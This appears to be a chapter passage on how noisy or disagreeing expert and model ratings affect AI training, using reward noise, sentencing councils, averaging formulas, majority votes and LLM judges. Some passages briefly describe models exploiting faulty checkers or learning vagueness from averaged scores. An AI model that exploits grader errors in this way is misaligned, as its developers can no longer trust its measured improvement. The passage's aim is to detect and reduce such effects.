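The formula for random flips applies to any comparison, so occasional slips by ethicists should also weaken learning more than they misdirect it. But this doesn't mean that 20% or 40% noise is safe.

A wrong answer key in mathematics often does little damage. If the right answer is 12, the key gives 15 and the model answers 17, the model still correctly gets no reward. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of the answer keys were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. A wrong choice in a pairwise comparison, however, always favours the worse answer.

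The models may also have learned much of the mathematics before this training. Gupta and Joshi report that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its score on one test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. When given the first 60% of each problem in that test, the same model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, which suggests that many were in its earlier training data. The cause of the gains is still disputed, but bad rewards will do less harm to a model that needs only a little training to use what it has already learned than to one that has to learn a new standard from them.

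Ethical ratings also contain principled disagreement. If 60% of a panel rejects comforting lies on principle and 40% accepts them, a noise correction would exaggerate the majority's view and treat the minority's as a mistake.

Researchers can measure the harm in these experiments because they have correct answers to compare with. A developer who trains a model on ethical ratings and tests it with the same raters, or with a reward model based on their ratings, may see only improvement, because the test contains the same errors that training exploited.

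#### Checking the model during training

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a grader's errors on outputs from the model being trained, at the start and end of training, because the errors can change as the model does. For ethical ratings, experts who did not supply the training data can compare answers from before and after training without knowing which is which. Suppose the reward model predicts that the new answers will win 75% of 200 comparisons, but the experts prefer them in only 55%. The standard error is about 3.5 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The developer can then look for features that have become more common, such as length, disclaimers or a reassuring tone, and have experts compare answers that differ only in one of those features.

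Using trusted ratings during training can also help. When Egashira and colleagues used a correct checker in one training step out of ten, accuracy no longer levelled off too early. They had to use it in every second step to prevent collapse, and in most cases the model still kept the habit that the faulty checker rewarded, alongside correct reasoning. Few developers could afford expert ratings that often, so finding an exploitable error before training starts is cheaper.

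## Combining several ratings into one

The most direct way to reduce noise is to have several experts rate the same answer and combine their ratings. This helps more when the experts make different mistakes and when the combined rating still reflects a standard that someone would defend. Some American courts tried a cautious version of this decades before anyone rated AI answers.

### Sentencing councils

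From about 1960, federal judges in Detroit met in groups of three for an hour before the day's hearings. Each had read the probation office's report on every defendant and made notes. The judge responsible for a case recommended a sentence, the other two gave theirs, and the three discussed the differences. The responsible judge then chose the sentence and could ignore the advice. Courts in Brooklyn and Chicago soon set up similar "sentencing councils".

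Diamond and Zeisel studied the Brooklyn and Chicago councils in *Sentencing Councils* (1975). According to Sporer's *Reducing Disparity in Judicial Sentencing* (1980), judges changed their sentences after the discussion in 42% of Brooklyn's cases and 33% of Chicago's in 1973. Disparity fell by only about 10% in each court.

Averaging would have done much more. If three judges form independent opinions and the court uses the average, the standard deviation of the sentences falls by 42% (1 − 1/√3). Suppose instead that the responsible judge moves only a fraction w of the way towards that average. The judge's own opinion then keeps a weight of 1 − 2w/3, each colleague's gets w/3, and the standard deviation shrinks to

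√(1 − 4w/3 + 2w²/3)

of its original size. A 10% drop corresponds to a w of about 0.15. Diamond and Zeisel used their own index of disparity, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that judges listened to their colleagues and then mostly kept to their own view.

#### Courts before and after they had councils

The Federal Judicial Center's *The Effects of Sentencing Councils on Sentencing Disparity* (1981) compared sentences before and after three courts introduced councils, mostly in the late 1950s and 1960s. The researchers looked separately at crimes such as forgery and car theft, and at the length of prison terms, length of supervision and share of offenders sent to prison.

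| Court | Disparity fell | No change | Disparity rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 4 categories | 4 | 1 |
| Detroit | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Brooklyn | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Chicago's judges wanted to reach a consensus, and a relatively large group advised on each case. Brooklyn's three-judge council hurried through many cases while other judges waited their turn, and its members showed little concern when they disagreed. The researchers suggest that judges who hear each other's views without trying to resolve their differences may become more aware of those differences and more attached to their own positions. They call the findings tentative because they studied only three courts.

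The two studies have opposite results for Brooklyn, but they cover different periods and make different comparisons. Diamond and Zeisel measured how far discussion narrowed the gap between judges in particular cases, while the Federal Judicial Center measured whether the whole court became more consistent over the years. Discussion could narrow the gap in each case even as the judges' starting positions grew further apart. The Second Circuit experiment also gave little sign that discussion had a lasting effect, since Brooklyn's judges varied widely when they sentenced alone.

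#### Panels that decide together

Some courts decide cases by a vote of several judges. This limits the power of one unusual judge, but the outcome can still depend on which judges are chosen for the panel. Suppose half of all judges would grant a certain asylum claim and half would refuse. Two judges drawn at random would reach opposite decisions 50% of the time. Two randomly drawn panels of three would also do so 50% of the time, because each panel is equally likely to have a majority on either side.

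If 70% of judges would grant the claim, two judges deciding alone disagree 42% of the time, two panels of three 34%, and two panels of nine 18%. Larger panels therefore make outcomes more predictable when most of the profession leans one way, but not when it is evenly divided.

### How much an average helps

Suppose each rater's score equals the correct score plus an error with variance σ². If the errors are independent, the average of n scores has an error variance of σ²/n, so four raters halve the typical error and a hundred reduce it to a tenth.

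Experts often make the same mistakes, however, because they had the same training or because the same fluent paragraph misled them. Let r be the correlation between two raters' errors. The sum of n errors then contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ²(r + (1 − r)/n).

Only the second term shrinks as the panel grows. If r is 0.3, ten raters give an error variance of 0.37σ², the same as about 2.7 independent raters (1/0.37). A panel of any size is equivalent to at most about 3.3 independent raters (1/0.3).

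A noise audit doesn't measure the part of the error that raters share. In this example, a developer relying on one would measure a noise² of 0.7σ² and predict that averaging ten raters leaves an error variance of 0.07σ², but the real figure is more than five times as large. To estimate r, the developer needs some items with a trustworthy answer that doesn't come from the panel, such as medical questions that a later test result settled. Ethical questions rarely have such answers, so any estimate of r for ethicists will be uncertain.

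### How many raters a reliable score needs

Averaging k raters divides the noise² in the intraclass correlation (ICC) by k. Writing ρ for the ICC of a single rater, this gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

reliability of the average = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

To find the number of raters needed for a target reliability R, the developer can rearrange it:

k = R(1 − ρ) / (ρ(1 − R)).

Three psychiatrists scored 360 mental health answers, and Jafari and colleagues report a single-rater ICC of 0.269 when they pool all eight factors. For the average of the three psychiatrists' scores, the formula gives a reliability of 0.807/1.538, or 0.525. The last column shows how many similar psychiatrists would be needed for a reliability of 0.80.

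| Factor | One rater | Average of three | Raters needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All factors pooled | 0.269 | 0.525 | 11 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 10 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 18 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 21 |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 42 |

The pooled ICC overstates reliability for six of the eight factors, whose average ICC is 0.21, probably because pooling counts the general difference between, say, harm scores and boundary scores as a real difference between items. The estimate for boundaries is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.051 to 0.123, so the number of raters needed could be anywhere from 29 to 75.

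No developer will hire 42 psychiatrists to score disclaimers. Subtracting each rater's offset would probably reduce the number of raters needed, and so would splitting the criterion in two.

The formula assumes that new raters resemble the old ones. It also counts any error that all raters share as a real difference between items. A reliability of 0.80 therefore means that another panel of the same kind would give similar scores, though those scores could still be wrong.

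### Averages that match nobody's standard

Psychiatrist A gave 170 answers a 4 for boundaries, and psychiatrist C gave 163 of those answers a 2. The average of those two scores is 3. If half of all psychiatrists scored like A and half like C, a large panel would reliably average about 3, although A would consider that too low and C too high. Jafari and colleagues argue that such averages may not reflect any clinical outlook.

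How much harm this does depends on how the standards differ. Suppose A gives 4 to an answer that refers the user to a doctor, and 5 to one that also mentions that it comes from an AI. C gives the same answers 2 and 5. C is stricter about the missing disclosure, but both prefer the second answer. The averages are 3 and 5, so training on them favours that answer too.

The result is worse when experts rank the answers in opposite orders. In the dementia example, one ethicist might score three kinds of advice very differently from another:

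| Advice to the daughter | Opposes deception | Accepts comforting lies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell him his wife has died | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Say she is out | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Suggest "doing what feels right" | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |

The evasive answer earns the highest reward, although neither ethicist thinks it is the best. A model trained on many such averages could learn to be vague whenever experts disagree. When the scores form two clusters, the developer should keep the clusters separate or refer the question to the people who set the model's principles.

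### Mean, median and majority vote

Suppose five experts score an answer 4, 4, 4, 5 and 1. The mean is 3.6 and the median is 4. If the 1 was a slip, the median is better because the outlier doesn't affect it. If the fifth expert was the only one to notice a dangerous drug interaction, the mean reflects the warning slightly, but 3.6 is still far too high. Outlying low scores on safety questions deserve review before they are averaged.

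When errors follow a bell curve and nobody makes wild mistakes, the mean is more precise than the median. The median's error variance is about 35% larger with three raters, and the difference approaches 57% as the number of raters grows. The median is also unstable when a panel has two camps. For example, scores of 2, 2, 2, 5 and 5 have a median of 2. If one rater who gave a 2 is replaced by one who gives a 5, the median rises to 5, while the mean rises only from 3.2 to 3.8.

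#### When majorities are right

Verdicts such as "acceptable" or "answer 1 is better" are usually combined by majority vote. If three independent raters are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time, because all three are right in 0.7³ of cases and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7² × 0.3. The table extends this to larger panels and to two less favourable situations.

| Raters | Each is right 70% of the time on every item | Right 80% of the time on most items, 30% on one in five | Right 40% of the time on every item |
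|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% | 35% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% | 32% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% | 27% |

In the middle column, individual raters are also right 70% of the time overall, but one item in five misleads most of them. Adding raters makes the panel nearly always right on the ordinary items and nearly always wrong on the misleading ones, so its accuracy can't rise much above 80%. If most raters are wrong more often than right, as in the last column, the majority vote of a larger panel is less accurate than one person.

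Rubrics add a complication that legal scholars call the doctrinal paradox when it arises in courts with several judges. Suppose an answer is acceptable only if it is both accurate and respectful.

| Rater | Accurate? | Respectful? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The answer passes if the developer takes a majority on each criterion and then applies the rule, but it fails if the raters vote on the whole answer. The developer has to choose a procedure before seeing the results. Voting on each criterion makes the verdict easier to explain, but an answer can pass even when most of the panel rejects it.

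#### Weighting raters by estimated reliability

A simple majority counts a careless rater as much as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate each rater's reliability without knowing any correct answers. A simplified version works like this:

1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy by comparing their verdicts with these guesses.
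3. Recalculate the verdicts, giving more weight to raters who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

When two verdicts are equally common, an independent rater with accuracy p should get a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The first rater therefore outvotes five of the less accurate raters, whose weights add up to 2.03. The full method also estimates different kinds of mistake separately, so it can distinguish a rater who approves too often from one who rejects too often.

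Judging raters' reliability by how often they agree works well when their mistakes are independent and most of them do better than chance. But it can underrate people who are right for reasons their colleagues missed. For example, three general practitioners and two pharmacists might check 100 answers and agree on 70. If the other 30 contain a subtle dosing error that only the pharmacists notice, the method can rate the pharmacists as less reliable because they are outnumbered.

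The first guess is that all 30 answers are safe. The pharmacists then appear to be right 70% of the time and get a weight of 0.85 each, while the practitioners appear almost perfect. Even if the developer caps the practitioners' accuracy at 99%, each gets a weight of 4.60. The majority's rating now seems nearly certain, although a three-to-two split should have prompted a closer look. If a later answer goes to both pharmacists and only one practitioner, the practitioner's rating still outweighs the pharmacists' combined ratings.

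The same can happen to an ethicist with a defensible minority view, because the method would count their principled votes as errors. A developer can reduce this risk by estimating reliability separately for each subject, using only items with independently checked answers, such as a drug dose or a legal deadline. On contested moral questions, equal weights are easier to defend if the developer chose the panel openly.

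### Discussion before or after rating

Sentencing councils combined opinions through conversation. To test the effect of conversation, Sporer gave 277 psychology students an armed robbery case. Some discussed it in groups of three before each chose a prison sentence alone, and others wrote an opinion instead of talking. Half of the students had also written down a prison sentence beforehand. The table shows the average standard deviation, in years, of the final prison sentences within groups of three.

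| | Wrote a sentence first | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion | 3.76 | 2.56 |
| Discussed the sentence | 2.03 | 1.42 |
| Also discussed the goals of punishment | 2.07 | 1.25 |

Discussion reduced the spread by about 45% whether or not students had written down a sentence first. Talking about the goals of punishment made no significant difference to agreement within groups. Sporer thinks writing down a sentence commits people to it, and recommends that council members not do so. But students who wrote down a sentence first also varied more without discussion, so resistance to colleagues' arguments can't be the whole explanation.

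Agreement within a group doesn't guarantee agreement between groups, because each group can settle on its own figure. The result then depends on which group gets the case. The overall spread across all students fell much less clearly, and Sporer reports a reduction only for those who had also discussed goals.

Discussion gives some people more influence than others. If five raters have independent errors with variance σ², and they all adopt a consensus score that gives one confident member 60% of the weight and the other four 10% each, the error variance of that score is (0.6² + 4 × 0.1²)σ², or 0.4σ². This equals the error variance from averaging 2.5 independent raters instead of five, even though the panel's members agree perfectly. Discussion can also move the average. Sporer found no such shift himself, but his review of earlier experiments found a weak tendency for groups to become more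 lenient.

Still, averaging ratings before discussion wastes information that only one person has. In the case of the missed drug interaction, the fifth expert could quickly persuade the other four, and the panel's average would fall from 3.6 to about 1. Discussion helps most when raters know different facts, and least when they all know the same facts and are each making small, random errors.

A developer can get much of both benefits by having raters score alone, exchange reasons without revealing their scores, and then score alone again. The first scores are the safer default, as with blind first ratings, unless the exchange brought out a checkable fact.

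A developer can test whether discussion helps by using two separate panels. If the panels' averages move closer together after discussion, the discussion has probably reduced noise. If members of each panel agree more but the two averages stay as far apart as before, the members have mainly conformed to each other. The averages could also converge because both panels found the same mistake persuasive, so the developer should read the panelists' reasons as well.

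### Model graders as panel members

A language model can score thousands of answers for the price of a few hours of a psychiatrist's time. If the developer sets it to choose its most likely output, it will give nearly the same score for the same text each time. This removes most occasion noise, but asking again adds almost no information. Using a panel of different models seems to solve this problem, and recent studies have measured how well it works.

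*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared the verdicts of nine models with reference labels. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the formula for correlated errors gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 independent judges.

All nine models were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Some reference labels may be debatable, which would exaggerate the correlation between the models' errors. At the measured correlation, even an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

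*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges, even when all ten agreed. Using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not eliminate the errors the models shared. Model family mattered on one dataset, but the ten models there were still equivalent to only 3.36 independent judges.

Ignoring the correlation between votes on the same pair makes results look more certain than they are. In simulated samples of 100 pairs, a test that treated all 1,000 votes as independent found a statistically significant preference 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once.

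High agreement between models is therefore hard to interpret. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, used one model to label answers to legal questions and turned the labels into 1,220 preference pairs. When they rebuilt the pairs from other models' labels, 91.7% kept the same preferred answer and only 1.2% reversed. The choice of model hardly affected which answer was preferred, but the models could all have misread the same legal point.

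Disagreement between models is more informative because it shows which decisions a person should review. In a study of citations, Leung and colleagues had six models make the same 1,248 decisions, and a person reviewed them all. The models were unanimous on 870. No single model reliably matched the reviewer on the other 378. Individual models agreed with the reviewer on 38% to 85% of the disputed decisions about whether a source was relevant, and on 43% to 67% of those about whether it supported the claim.

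The reviewer could see the models' verdicts, so approval of the unanimous decisions is weak evidence that they were correct. A developer should also send experts a random sample of unanimous items, without showing them the verdicts, to find errors that all the models share.

Paying more for a model may not help either. On source relevance, GPT-5-mini did best of eight models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost roughly 14 times as much per decision, did worst. On factual support, the differences between the eight were within the margin of error.

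#### Adding models to an expert panel

Suppose three experts and the nine models in the first study all have the same error variance, and the experts' errors are independent of each other and of the models'. Averaging all 12 scores equally gives the models three quarters of the weight, and the result is worth about 3.6 independent raters. If the developer first averages the models and then gives that average 2.18 times the weight of each expert, the result is worth about 5.2 independent raters.

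Those assumptions favour the models, which may be less accurate than experts on ethical questions or share experts' mistakes. None of these studies measured error correlations on expert ethical ratings, where models trained on similar text and principles might share even more errors. Until a developer has measured these correlations on its own material, it is safer to treat a group of models as one panel member.

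### More raters or more items

A developer with money for 1,200 ratings can buy one rating each for 1,200 answers or 12 each for 100 answers. The right choice depends on what the ratings are for. Suppose the real differences between answers have a variance of 1 and noise² is 2.7. The single-rater ICC is then 0.27, close to the psychiatrists' pooled figure.

| Design | Standard error of the average score | Reliability of each answer's score |
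|---|---|---|
| 1,200 answers, 1 rater each | 0.056 | 0.27 |
| 400 answers, 3 raters each | 0.069 | 0.53 |
| 100 answers, 12 raters each | 0.111 | 0.82 |

One rater per answer is best for estimating how good a model's answers are on average, because each new answer reduces the effects of both noise and the choice of answers. The same broadly holds for training a reward model, which can combine evidence across items. In both cases the developer should still spread the work over many raters.

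New items may cost money too, for example if a clinician has to write each question. For estimating an average, the best number of raters per item is then roughly

√((noise² / case variance) × (cost of an item / cost of a rating)).

If writing an item costs as much as three ratings, the formula gives √(2.7 × 3), or about three raters. If items cost almost nothing, it gives less than one, which rounds up to one.

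Developers need several raters per item when the individual score matters, such as when the item will be a fixed test question or a worked example in the instructions, or when they will use the score to decide whether an answer is safe. They also need several raters per item on a sample of any dataset, because they can't measure pattern noise with only one rating per item.

When raters choose between two options, a team can get a three-person majority with fewer ratings by having two people judge each item and adding a third only if they disagree, since a third vote can't overturn two matching ones. In *ClinAlign*, all three physicians agreed on 55.2% of the pairs. On the other 44.8%, two of the three agreed, and those two would have been the first two raters about a third of the time. The first two would therefore have matched on about 70% of all pairs, and the team could have produced the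 same majority labels without about 4,900 of its 21,102 ratings.

Skipping the third rating when the first two match saves money, but the developer doesn't learn which matching pairs a third physician would have disputed. On suicide and self-harm, where two raters may easily miss the same danger, the third rating is always worth paying for.
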